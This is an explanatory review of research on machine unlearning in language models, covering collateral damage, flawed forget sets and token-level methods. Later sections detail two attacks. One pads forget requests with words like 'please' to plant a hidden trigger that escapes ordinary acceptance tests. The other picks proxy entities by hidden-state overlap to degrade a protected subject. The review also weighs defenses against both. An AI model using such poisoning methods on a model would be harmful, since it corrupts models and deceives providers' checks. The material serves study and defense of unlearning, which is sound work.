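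Ko and colleagues wanted to find losses that such scores miss. They define a knowledge hole as a well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also process images, and defines a hole by how close the input's representation is to the forget set.

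Their first set of questions came from keywords in the forget texts. If a text explains how to mix two substances into a bomb, for example, a harmless question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For the second set, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions, on any topic, that the unlearned model would answer badly. The reward was highest when the answer was gibberish. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 10. The unlearned models got the lowest grade on 75.2% of the questions in the first set and 98.7% of those in the second.

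The researchers kept only questions that had already produced gibberish during the search, so the 98.7% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would run into a hole. It shows that unlearning can break answers on topics with no obvious connection to the forget set. The 75.2% is more worrying, because they wrote the keyword questions without looking at how any particular unlearned model performed. But with three of the four methods, they trained until the model gave no harmful answers, and a provider might stop earlier.

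They also tried to repair the damage by training the model on the holes they had found, or by adding those questions to the retain set and unlearning again. New holes appeared in both cases, and restoring the lost answers conflicted with removing the harmful ones.

Ko and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests may also overstate how much utility survives unlearning, because a model that can still pick the right option may be unable to write a coherent answer.

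### A harmless question with a forgotten subject nearby

Real prompts don't divide neatly into forgotten and retained subjects. A student might mention a virus or paste in a citation and then ask something harmless. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, call performance on such prompts forget-adjacent utility. Let U_ret be the model's average score on ordinary harmless questions. Let U_adj be its score on the same questions after someone adds text related to the forgotten subject, without changing the question or its correct answer. The loss is

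Δ = U_ret − U_adj

Three tests measured U_adj in models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The first follows Dang and colleagues and inserts content from the forgotten subject into an MMLU question. The second puts a WMDP question before an MMLU question and scores only the MMLU answer. The third uses two prompts that differ only in a short cue before the question, which is harmless in one prompt and close to the hazardous subject in the other.

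The table gives Zephyr-7B's percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would score about 25%. RMU-LAT is representation misdirection (RMU) combined with adversarial training, and RA² is the researchers' own method.

| Model | Plain MMLU | Forgotten content inserted | WMDP question first | Hazard-related cue first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
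| GA | 27.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.8 |
| GD | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

RMU loses only 1.6 points on plain MMLU, but its accuracy falls close to guessing when a WMDP question comes first. RMU-LAT does slightly better than RMU on plain MMLU and worse on all three other tests. GA damages the model so much that the added text makes little difference. RMU does more visible damage to Qwen3-8B, which loses 15.6 points on plain MMLU and 28.5 points when a WMDP question comes first.

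The longer prompt can't explain much of this, because the original Zephyr model loses only 2.2 points when a WMDP question comes first. The cue test supports this, since RMU's scores for the four answer options moved farther from the original model's after the hazard-related cue than after the harmless one. But RMU's accuracy fell by only about three points in that test, so a brief mention lowers accuracy much less than a whole question does.

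In one example, the researchers asked the RMU model which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. When they put a preface with terms such as "biosecurity" before the same question, the model's answer began "This is a saaaa".

RA² pulls each hidden state of a forget text toward the nearest of several thousand hidden states from retain texts, rather than toward a random vector as RMU does. The later layers can process these retain-text states normally. A second loss, at a higher layer, keeps the model's hidden states on retain texts close to the original model's. When a WMDP question came first, the RA² model got 42.2% right, much better than RMU but still 13.7 points below the original model.

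To check that the direction was responsible, Ling and colleagues reversed the pull, so that training pushed forget states away from retained ones. The model forgot roughly as much as before, and its MMLU score was 57.1% instead of 56.6%. But its accuracy with a WMDP question first was 24.0%, down from 43.0%. Measuring only forgetting and MMLU would not have shown a provider which model was better.

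### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

A person who asks for deletion usually can't see what the model has learned about them, so the request may not match what the model knows. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call this mismatch forget-set misalignment. They describe two cases: under-unlearning, where the request leaves out something the model knows, and out-of-knowledge unlearning, where it includes something the model never learned.

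They created both cases with TOFU's invented authors. For each of 20 target authors, they trained Llama 2 7B on ten question-and-answer pairs and held back five others. They also trained it on all the pairs for the remaining 180 authors. They then used GA to make the model forget five of the ten learned pairs for each target, either alone or together with the five held-back pairs. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after 60 updates.

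| Facts | Before unlearning | Request covers learned facts only | Request adds never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

When the request covered only facts the model had learned, the model's recall of the same author's omitted facts fell about as much as its recall of facts about completely different authors. Forgetting half of what the model knew about someone therefore had almost no specific effect on the other half, so the model could still reveal a detail that the person accidentally left out of the request.

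This seems to conflict with the evidence that damage concentrates on neighbors. A possible explanation is that facts about the same subject do not necessarily have similar hidden states. The model learned each invented fact from its own question-and-answer pair, so two facts about one author may have little in common except the name, whereas facts about a famous person appear together in many pretraining texts.

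Adding never-learned facts to the request caused very little extra forgetting but much more damage elsewhere. Faster forgetting doesn't fully explain the difference. After 48 updates, the larger request had lowered the score on the requested facts only to 0.350, but the score on the other invented authors had already fallen to 0.435.

Kim and colleagues explain this by the inner product of the forget and retain gradients, which was much larger for never-learned facts than for learned ones. They suggest that the gradient has something specific to act on when a fact was learned, but overlaps broadly with the gradients of retained knowledge when it was not.

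GA also pushes hardest on improbable tokens, so facts the model doesn't know dominate the first updates, which probably adds to the problem. NPO would not prevent this at the start, because its first update is the same as GA's. An honest person can easily include such facts in a forget request by mistake, and a malicious person could include them deliberately.

The proposed remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. The provider gives the model only a person's name and collects its claims about that person over five attempts. GPT-4o splits the claims into single facts, and follow-up questions bring out more details, such as the publication year of a book the model mentioned. The provider then turns the facts into questions and asks the model each one five times. It discards facts that the model contradicts too often and uses the rest as the forget set.

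Even so, the TOFU model had not learned 54% of the facts in the resulting forget sets during training. The share was 68% with RWKU's procedure and 91% when the researchers simply had a model recall question-and-answer pairs. The loss on retained authors rose more when the forget sets had more of these unknown facts, by 0.11 at 54%, 0.31 at 68% and 3.53 at 91%.

With GA, CONFS did less damage than a forget set made of the actual training questions. The probability for the retained authors was 0.621 with CONFS and 0.331 with the training questions, although CONFS also forgot slightly less. With GD, CONFS did more damage, with a probability of 0.781 against 0.843 for the training questions. CONFS is also limited to facts about people and things that fit into short questions.

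These results raise a doubt about the RWKU scores, because in RWKU experiments the model usually writes its own forget texts. If the model made up part of those texts, some of the loss on neighbors came from the forget set rather than the unlearning method. Models know much more about famous people than about TOFU's fictitious authors, so the made-up share is probably smaller in RWKU.

### Incomplete, rewritten and watermarked forget sets

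Other imperfections in a forget set matter surprisingly little. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) masked 30% of the tokens in forget texts at random, had a language model paraphrase the texts, or had it rewrite them with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that identifies a text as machine-written.

RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP from 63.9% to 32.3% with the original texts, and to between 31.3% and 33.8% with the altered texts. With the altered texts, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of its value after ordinary unlearning. The questions that the unlearned models got wrong overlapped by more than 93%.

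Unlearning was only partly robust to changes in the forget texts. Forgetting became noticeably weaker when the researchers masked more than about 30% of the tokens. The strongest watermark, which made the texts clumsy and repetitive, left WMDP accuracy at 37.6%. Rewriting the forget texts also worsened side effects when NPO was used to remove the Harry Potter books, lowering the score on retained knowledge from 57.2 to 50.7.

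To explain the tolerance, Wang and colleagues had a language model mark the words that mattered most for forgetting, such as the names of diseases. Rewritten texts kept 94.5% of these words and watermarked ones 92.3%. RMU forgot roughly as much when the forget set contained only these words. The researchers conclude that unlearning responds to meaning more than to surface wording. Their evidence doesn't quite establish that. The rewritten texts kept most of the important words as well as the meaning, so a method that responded only to certain words would have given similar results.

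Unlearning can tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes, because random disturbances mostly cancel out when training adds up the effects of many texts. If 1,000 texts each add a disturbance of size 1 in a random direction, the total is about √1000, or 32. If someone chooses the changes so that all the disturbances point the same way, the total is 1,000. Random masking weakens the intended signal but doesn't replace it with a competing one.

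Never-learned facts are an intermediate case. A requester may choose them without intending harm, but their gradients consistently overlap with those of retained knowledge, so their effects add up. Rewriting avoids this problem if it adds no new facts, and Wang and colleagues instructed the model not to add any.

Their tests would also miss some targeted damage. A model that failed only when a prompt contained a particular everyday word could still do well on MMLU and on questions about retained books. Wang and colleagues explicitly limited their study to natural noise, excluding deliberate poisoning.

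### Forgetting only the words that carry the information

If a few words carry most of the target knowledge, a provider could direct the unlearning at those words alone. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title needs to be unlearned. Xu and colleagues found that words carrying the target knowledge made up 9.5% of the original model's answers on RWKU and 16.0% on MUSE. Most methods also lower the probability of the rest of the answer, including ordinary words that the model needs elsewhere.

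Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of finding the unwanted words. One is to ask ChatGPT. The other is to hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the context. If DistilBERT guesses correctly, the word counts as general and the provider keeps it.

Applying unlearning only to the unwanted words preserved little of the model's utility on its own. Using NPO to forget 5% of TOFU's authors cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and restricting NPO to the unwanted words still cut it by 74%, to about 0.20. The loss on the general words also rose, even though the objective did not target them. Zhou and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on the general words, which slowed the decline considerably.

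They also replaced NPO's loss. A method that lowers a word's probability can do so by raising the logits of all the other words, which disturbs the model's predictions more widely. Their loss depends only on the logits of the unwanted words:

(2/β) · log(1 + exp(−β · (z₀ − z)))

Here z is the average logit of the unwanted words under the new model, and z₀ is the same average under the original model. The loss falls as z drops below z₀, but more slowly as the gap grows. With both changes, the model kept most of its utility, which the researchers report as over 85% after forgetting 1% or 5% of the authors and 70% after forgetting 10%.

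The results on MUSE were less impressive. Without a retain set, the score on retained knowledge fell to zero for both news and books. With a retain set, the method scored 43.7 on retained news, barely above NPO's 42.4. It scored 54.7 on the news it should have forgotten, compared with 63.7 for the original model and 31.7 for a retrained one, so it still had much of that knowledge. On books, it scored 42.1 on retained knowledge, well above NPO's 10.6 but below the 52.7 of a simplified version of NPO.

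Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. Their method rewards each word separately, whereas earlier methods gave the whole answer a single reward. A word gets −1 if it reveals the target knowledge, +1 if it belongs to a refusal, and 0 otherwise. With one training algorithm, this lowered the score on the forgotten person from 32.5 to 25.6 and the neighbor score from 71.9 to 70.4. With another, the score on the forgotten person fell from 30.3 to 27.7, and the neighbor score rose from 61.4 to 63.9. Word-level rewards mainly improved forgetting, and the neighbor score improved more when the researchers trained more often on retain texts close to the forget set.

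## Experiments with forget sets padded with common words

In 2023, *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* reported that a user could damage an image classifier by slightly altering pictures before asking the provider to forget them. The user needed only ordinary queries to find alterations that moved each picture toward the boundary where the classifier changes its label. A classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 recognized 81.7% of test airplanes after unlearning 400 unaltered airplane pictures, but only about 29.5% after unlearning altered versions of the same pictures.

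In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, Ren and colleagues describe a similar attack on language models, the Stealthy Attack, which pads the forget set with common words. The requester doesn't even need to query the model, because a few stock phrases containing a word such as "please" are enough.

### How a common word becomes a trigger

The forget loss falls whether the model links ignorance to the target's name or to an ordinary word in the same prompt. Padding the prompts with a common word makes the second link more likely. A request to forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors covers 20 authors, with 20 questions each. If the requester adds "please" to a third of the questions, the word appears in about 130 of them. A weight change that links ignorance to "please" therefore lowers the loss on far more examples than one that links it to any single name.

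For TOFU, Ren and colleagues rewrote each forget question with probability 0.33 to include phrases such as "Could you please tell me" or a closing "please?". For RWKU, whose forget texts are prose passages about famous people, they added "Then" before sentences at the same rate. The added tokens made up 2.13% of the TOFU forget text and 1.12% of the RWKU text. These percentages understate the padding's strength because the polite phrase comes before the answer. In a third of the TOFU examples, the model therefore has "please" in its context for every word of the answer it is learning to avoid.

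### Results with invented authors

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, small models from 2024. They unlearned with gradient difference (GD), negative preference optimization (NPO) and "I don't know" training. They then asked each model about the retained invented authors, real authors and general world knowledge, with and without "please" in the question. The table gives the results for forgetting 10% of the invented authors. The scores are ROUGE-L recall, from 0 to 1, averaged over the three groups of questions and five runs.

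| Model and method | Plain questions, honest request | Plain questions, padded request | With "please", honest request | With "please", padded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 |
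| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 |

With GD, the padded request cut Llama's score on questions containing "please" from 0.683 to 0.160, while its score on plain questions rose slightly. After an honest request, adding "please" to the questions lowered the score by only 0.019. Of the six combinations, only Mistral with GD did worse on plain questions after the padded request than after the honest one.

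Even the honest GD request lowered Llama's score on plain questions by 0.238, from 0.940 before unlearning to 0.702. Padding the forget set lowered the score by another 0.523, but only on questions containing "please".

NPO's gentler updates gave little protection. With Llama, the padding lowered NPO's score on "please" questions by 0.189 when the request covered 5% of the authors and by 0.515 when it covered 10%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps explains the difference, since a larger forget set takes more steps per pass. Between steps 10 and 20, the model began both to fail on "please" questions and to forget the target authors. A provider who stopped training early enough to avoid the damage would probably also have stopped before the model forgot much.

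Ren and colleagues also computed the average probability per token that the model gave to the correct answer. For Llama with GD, padding lowered this probability from 0.521 to 0.291 on questions with "please". For "I don't know" training, it fell only from 0.594 to 0.561, even though the score for the model's actual answers fell from 0.496 to 0.164. The model trained to say "I don't know" seems to have kept most of the knowledge without using it in its answers. This fits the view that unlearning teaches the model to respond to a cue.

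The attack also worked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. With GD, Llama's score on ordinary questions containing "please" fell from 0.737 to 0.093, which was lower than its score of 0.354 on the authors it was supposed to forget. In this case the score on questions without "please" also fell, from 0.728 to 0.546, which a provider might notice.

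However, an attacker couldn't rely on a particular amount of damage. For Llama with GD, the score of 0.160 has a standard deviation of 0.188 across the five runs. Since no score can be negative, at least one run must have scored above 0.3. Mistral with NPO varied much less, with a score of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.018.

The experiments also do not show exactly what the trigger is. Ren and colleagues tried only one word on each dataset and did not separate the effect of "please" from that of the phrases around it, so the models may have responded partly to the phrase "please tell me".

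### Results with famous people

Few real requesters could ask a provider to forget 20 people at once. The RWKU experiments were closer to an ordinary request, because each forget set covered a single celebrity. Ren and colleagues used texts about a second celebrity as the retain set and tested the model on a third. They repeated this with five sets of celebrities.

The damage was smaller than on TOFU but still substantial. With GD, adding "then" to the forget texts lowered the score on questions containing that word from 0.607 to 0.415 for Llama and from 0.589 to 0.289 for Mistral. With NPO, the score fell from 0.450 to 0.382 for Llama and from 0.536 to 0.392 for Mistral. The attack was also a little less selective, as the score on plain questions fell by about 0.05 in three of the four combinations of model and unlearning method.

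The smaller effect may be due to the lower share of added words, but the experiments also differed in the format of the forget texts, the learning rates and the trigger word. The results don't show which of these mattered.

### Why ordinary acceptance tests would miss the damage

Before deploying an unlearned model, a provider would normally check that it has forgotten the target and still answers other questions. In the Llama experiment with GD, the model unlearned on the padded forget set would pass both checks. It scored 0.008 on the forgotten authors, compared with 0.005 after the honest request, and it answered plain questions better than the honestly unlearned model did.

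Including a few polite questions in the test set would not help much. Based on the scores in the table, nearly 9% of the test questions would have to contain "please" before the padded model scored lower overall than the honest model. Below that share, the padded model's small advantage on plain questions outweighs its failures on polite ones. A provider would need to report scores on polite questions separately, which requires already suspecting the word "please".

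The earlier attack on image classifiers was easier to detect. In the experiment with 400 airplane pictures, accuracy across all classes was 79.3% after the honest request and 73.5% after the altered one. A provider could also test each of the ten classes and see that the model no longer recognized airplanes. With a language model, the provider has no such short list to test, because the attacker can choose any common word or phrase. The provider could narrow the search by finding ordinary words that occur unusually often in the forget set and adding them to its test questions.

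### Scope-aware Unlearning

Ren and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't require the provider to find the trigger. They argue that the usual objective teaches a model to act ignorant when it sees a forget cue and to behave normally when it doesn't, but never teaches it what to do when a cue appears in an otherwise normal prompt. Scope-aware Unlearning adds examples of that situation:

minimize over θ:  L_u + η · L_train(y | x_f ⊕ x)

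L_u is the original unlearning objective. The prompt x and its answer y come from the retain set, x_f is a prompt from the forget set, and ⊕ joins the two prompts. L_train is the ordinary training loss, and η sets the weight of the extra term. For example, the joined prompt might ask politely who wrote the invented book *Watermelon on the Moon* and then ask where the Eiffel Tower is. The model learns to answer the second question correctly despite the first. Any trigger in the forget set also appears in some of the joined prompts, so the model is trained to ignore it. The provider can build these prompts from texts already in each training batch.

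The next table shows the effect of the extra term when the request was padded. Each cell gives the score without the term, then the score with it.

| Model and method | Forgotten authors (lower is better) | Plain questions | Questions with "please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 0.008 → 0.199 | 0.752 → 0.750 | 0.160 → 0.684 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.225 → 0.256 | 0.765 → 0.763 | 0.217 → 0.734 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.029 → 0.029 | 0.574 → 0.689 | 0.164 → 0.596 |
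| Mistral, GD | 0.002 → 0.005 | 0.378 → 0.410 | 0.056 → 0.216 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.068 → 0.007 | 0.584 → 0.438 | 0.012 → 0.198 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.027 → 0.029 | 0.515 → 0.455 | 0.192 → 0.373 |

On Llama, the repair restored the score on "please" questions to at least its level after an honest request. With GD, however, it also raised the score on the forgotten authors from 0.008 to 0.199. A person whose data the provider had promised to remove would have reason to object, although NPO also scored 0.199 after an honest request. The GD score after the repair varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.109.

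The drawback may depend on η. Ren and colleagues set η to 2 for Llama with GD when the request covered 5% of the authors, and raised it to 12 for the larger request. At the lower setting, the score on the forgotten authors was only 0.020, but the score on "please" questions recovered to 0.558, short of the 0.662 after an honest request. This is weak evidence of a trade-off because the forget sets also differed in size, but it suggests that a provider would have to tune η for different requests without knowing which were malicious.

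The repair worked much less well on Mistral. With NPO, it left most of the attack's damage in place, raising the score on "please" questions to only 0.198, compared with 0.556 after an honest request. It also lowered the score on plain questions from 0.584 to 0.438. With "I don't know" training, the score on "please" questions recovered to 0.373 out of a possible 0.437.

Mistral did far better on RWKU. With GD, the extra term raised its score on questions containing "then" from 0.289 to 0.797. Its score on plain questions reached 0.835, compared with 0.610 after honest unlearning and 0.842 for the original model. Ren and colleagues think the extra term reinforced correct answers from the retain set, and that this helped more on RWKU because its forget and retain texts are less alike than TOFU's invented authors.

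If so, some of the benefit may have come from training harder on the retain set. The extra term had a weight of 10 for GD and 40 for NPO on RWKU, and Ren and colleagues did not compare it with an equal increase in the ordinary retain loss. They also tested the repair only on padded requests. Its drawbacks for honest requests, which a provider would presumably receive far more often, are unknown, as is its performance against an attacker who knows about it.

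### Defenses borrowed from data poisoning

Padding a forget set resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data, so Ren and colleagues tried two defenses against poisoning. The first was to fine-tune the unlearned model further on clean questions and answers about other invented authors, hoping that it would stop responding to the trigger. The second was to remove suspicious texts before unlearning by discarding the third of the forget set with the highest loss, meaning the texts to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

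The table averages the results for GD, NPO and "I don't know" training, again with 10% of the authors in a padded request.

| Model | Defense | Forgotten authors (lower is better) | Plain questions | Questions with "please" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.087 | 0.697 | 0.180 |
| Llama | Later fine-tuning | 0.343 | 0.776 | 0.537 |
| Llama | Removing high-loss texts | 0.124 | 0.676 | 0.336 |
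| Llama | Scope-aware Unlearning | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.671 |
| Mistral | None | 0.032 | 0.492 | 0.087 |
| Mistral | Later fine-tuning | 0.304 | 0.553 | 0.213 |
| Mistral | Removing high-loss texts | 0.072 | 0.508 | 0.181 |
| Mistral | Scope-aware Unlearning | 0.014 | 0.434 | 0.262 |

Later fine-tuning weakened the trigger but also brought back much of the forgotten material. On Mistral with NPO, it brought back forgotten material without weakening the trigger. The score on the forgotten authors rose to 0.368, while the score on "please" questions stayed at 0.002. Fine-tuning after every request would also add compute to a procedure whose main attraction is that it needs little.

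Removing high-loss texts helped less, because a polite phrase hardly changes how probable a question is. The filter discarded about as many texts as the attacker had padded, so a perfect detector would have removed all the padded texts. The score on "please" questions improved somewhat, but was still half of what Scope-aware Unlearning achieved on Llama.

The comparison is less clear on Mistral. On "please" questions, Scope-aware Unlearning was only 0.049 better than later fine-tuning, and on plain questions it was 0.119 worse. Its advantage on Mistral was that the model still forgot what it was supposed to forget.

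### Would unlearning only the target words help?

Zhou and colleagues, among others, have tried word-level unlearning, which seems at first sight to remove the weakness that the attack exploits. The methods differ in how they choose or weight words. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) uses two assistant models and selects the words on which their predictions differ most. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to words where the model's prediction is more uncertain, because such words tend to carry more information. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns the weights by checking where the forget loss conflicts with performance on the retain set. In tests on TOFU and on hazardous knowledge, *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) found that word-level versions of existing methods consistently forgot better and preserved more utility than the originals.

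Word-level unlearning methods choose which words the model should stop predicting, but the attack works through the words that come before them. In a TOFU question, "please" is part of the prompt, and the forget loss applies only to the answer. A word-level method would rightly keep the names and dates in that answer as targets, so the model would still see "please" in the context each time it learned to avoid predicting them.

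Word-level selection might weaken the attack by reducing the number of loss terms that involve the trigger. It could help more with prose, where the model also learns to predict the added words. But a method that looks for conflicts with the retain set may find none if the retain set doesn't contain the trigger. The defense would also have to act on the context, for example by varying or deleting common words in forget prompts during training. Ren and colleagues considered excluding ordinary words but decided it would be difficult, partly because it is unclear which words count as ordinary. In a sentence about an author born in 1988, for instance, the year could be ordinary text or part of what the provider has to remove.

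A provider who writes the forget set itself avoids the problem of padded wording, as *From Anchors to Supervision* recommends.

### Related evidence from 2026

By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a replication of the Stealthy Attack, so its exact figures come from one group's experiments with two models. The underlying weakness has better support. Dang and colleagues had already found that a single forgotten term can disrupt answers to unrelated questions, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a similar effect with a word that has ordinary uses. After making Llama 3.2 3B forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the researchers asked it ten harmless questions that used "Challenger" in other ways, once with a capital letter and once without.

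A model unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU) produced gibberish on all ten capitalized questions, apparently because it had learned to react to the capitalized form of the word. A model unlearned by training it to reply "No idea" inserted stray copies of "No" into six of the ten answers to capitalized questions and two of the answers to lowercase ones. GD gave badly degraded answers to both kinds of question. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but it twice brought up the disaster in answer to unrelated questions. Ten questions are too few for precise rates, and "Challenger" is much more closely tied to its forget set than "please" is. Still, these failures occurred without an attacker and differed by method, so a provider looking for triggers would have to check for irrelevant or incoherent answers as well as false claims of ignorance.

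A more elaborate attack targets reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the attacker uses optimization to choose forget data that will corrupt both the written reasoning and the final answer once unlearned. This is harder than adding stock phrases because the attacker must anticipate how the provider's training will change the model. Li and colleagues leave the wording unchanged and rely only on which names they ask the provider to remove.

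## Experiments that damage a subject the request never names

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published the Proxy Unlearning Attack. The requester names only proxy entities, which are permitted in forget requests and have representations that overlap with the target's. The target might be a company, a medical term or a demographic group that the provider would refuse to remove.

Each request looks legitimate because it is legitimate on its own. The provider removes the named entities and then tests the model only on those entities. Li and colleagues point out that the same damage can happen by accident when an honest person names an entity that overlaps with a sensitive one.

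### Superposition

A hidden state made of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model represents many more people, places and ideas than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can fit the extra ones in. They trained very small networks on artificial data and found that one with two dimensions could store five features, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, if each feature seldom occurred. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

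Unlearning can turn this interference into lasting damage, because a weight update spreads to other concepts in proportion to their overlap.

Most overlaps between the output weights of different tokens are tiny, so an attacker has to search for pairs with unusually large ones. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured these overlaps in four families of open models. The typical size was about √(1/m), where m is the number of dimensions. For m = 4,096 that is about 0.016.

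### How the attacker chooses proxies

The attacker puts each entity's name into the same set of short prompts and records the hidden state at the name's tokens in every layer. Averaging over the prompts gives one list of numbers h per entity and layer. Comparing these lists directly would reveal little, because a language model's hidden states all point in roughly the same direction. Li and colleagues therefore whiten them first:

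h̃ = C^(−1/2) · h

C is the covariance matrix of all the entities' hidden states in that layer, and multiplying a hidden state by C^(−1/2) shrinks it along the directions in which hidden states are large. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, typically about 10 and 1 in size. Two entities with hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, almost entirely because they share the large number. Whitening turns these into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose similarity is 0.

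Two entities count as superposed if their whitened similarity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. The attacker discards pairs that overlap in only one or two layers, since these matches are often incidental. They also discard entities that overlap with almost everything, because removing those would damage the whole model, not just the target. They then ask for the remaining entities with the highest peak similarity to be forgotten.

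### Results with full access to the model

Li and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took up to 100,000 removable entities from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and the targets from three other collections covering general facts, biomedical terms and demographic groups. They unlearned the proxies with gradient ascent (GA) or negative preference optimization (NPO). To measure knowledge, they asked the models what each entity is, what category it belongs to and what people associate with it. A larger language model graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

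The table shows the average scores with white-box access and the full pool of 100,000 entities. The unrelated entities are neither targets nor proxies.

| Model and domain | Target: original | After GA | After NPO | Unrelated: original | After GA | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.485 | 0.760 | 0.588 | 0.643 |
| Llama, biomedical | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.442 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.700 |
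| Llama, demographic | 0.850 | 0.281 | 0.314 | 0.743 | 0.650 | 0.660 |
| Qwen, general | 0.840 | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.648 | 0.638 |
| Qwen, biomedical | 0.925 | 0.683 | 0.567 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.655 |
| Qwen, demographic | 0.899 | 0.623 | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.673 |

On average, scores fell by 0.331 on the targets and by 0.082 on the unrelated entities. Requests to forget the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered scores on the targets by only 0.052. In the worst case, Llama's score on demographic groups fell from 0.850 to 0.281, below its score of 0.382 on the entities it was supposed to forget.

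The damage was sometimes less selective. Li and colleagues also measured the loss per token on the model's original answers. After GA on Llama in the general-knowledge test, this loss averaged 78.7 for the targets and 30.7 for the unrelated entities. Picking tokens uniformly at random would give a loss of about 11.8, so GA made the model far less likely than random guessing to produce its original answers, even on unrelated subjects. With NPO, the loss on unrelated entities was 3.3.

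Li and colleagues used retain texts only in their later repair, so GA and NPO ran without a retain loss. A provider who trains on retain texts during unlearning might see less damage, especially if those texts cover the target.

The provider can't avoid the damage just by training less. In a separate test on Llama with demographic targets, one pass of GA over the forget texts lowered the target's score by 0.066 and the proxies' score by 0.033. Eight passes lowered them by 0.855 and 0.800. The two scores fell together, so training never reached a point where the model had forgotten the proxies but retained the target.

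The attack also depends on how many entities the requester can get removed. With one proxy per target, Llama's score on demographic groups fell by 0.117, and with sixteen it fell by 0.417. On Qwen, the drop stayed between 0.117 and 0.133 from eight proxies onward. A pool of 10,000 removable entities contained a suitable proxy for 63 demographic and 273 biomedical targets, while a pool of 100,000 contained one for 86 demographic and 1,069 biomedical targets. The larger pool therefore mainly exposed more targets. These experiments allowed requests to remove any Wikidata entity that the model knows, and a real provider might be stricter.

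### Choosing proxies on a related model

Li and colleagues also tested the attack without access to the target model's hidden states. They used Qwen 2.5 3B or 14B to choose proxies, then submitted those proxies to the 7B model. Averaged over the three domains and both unlearning methods, the targets lost 0.123 with proxies chosen using the 3B model and 0.221 with those chosen using the 14B model. They lost 0.242 when the attacker used the 7B model's own hidden states, and 0.062 when the requests were random.

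With GA, the 14B model's proxies did slightly more damage than the white-box ones on general and biomedical targets. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the model's internals, but does need a suitable related model. All three Qwen models come from the same developer and series, so the results don't show whether proxies chosen on one model family would work on another. That would matter for a closed model with no open relative.

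### Does the overlap cause the damage?

The random requests are the main evidence that overlap matters. They match the attack in the number of entities removed but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, not in how much the model forgot about them. If the model barely forgot the random entities, unlearning them would have done little damage to its other knowledge. The averages for each model show where this is a problem.

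| Model and request | Loss on targets | Loss on unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, chosen proxies | 0.420 | 0.097 |
| Llama, random entities | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Qwen, chosen proxies | 0.242 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, random entities | 0.062 | 0.050 |

On Llama, the random requests hardly affected anything, which weak unlearning would explain. The comparison on Qwen is more convincing because both kinds of request did similar damage to unrelated entities, but the chosen proxies did about four times as much damage to the targets. A better control would train until the model had forgotten both sets of entities equally well. It would also match the sets for name length and frequency, in case the search favors a certain kind of name.

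Even if the search finds harmful proxies, superposition may not explain them. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, unrelated concepts should overlap by only about 0.016, so pairs that overlap by 0.9 probably have something in common.

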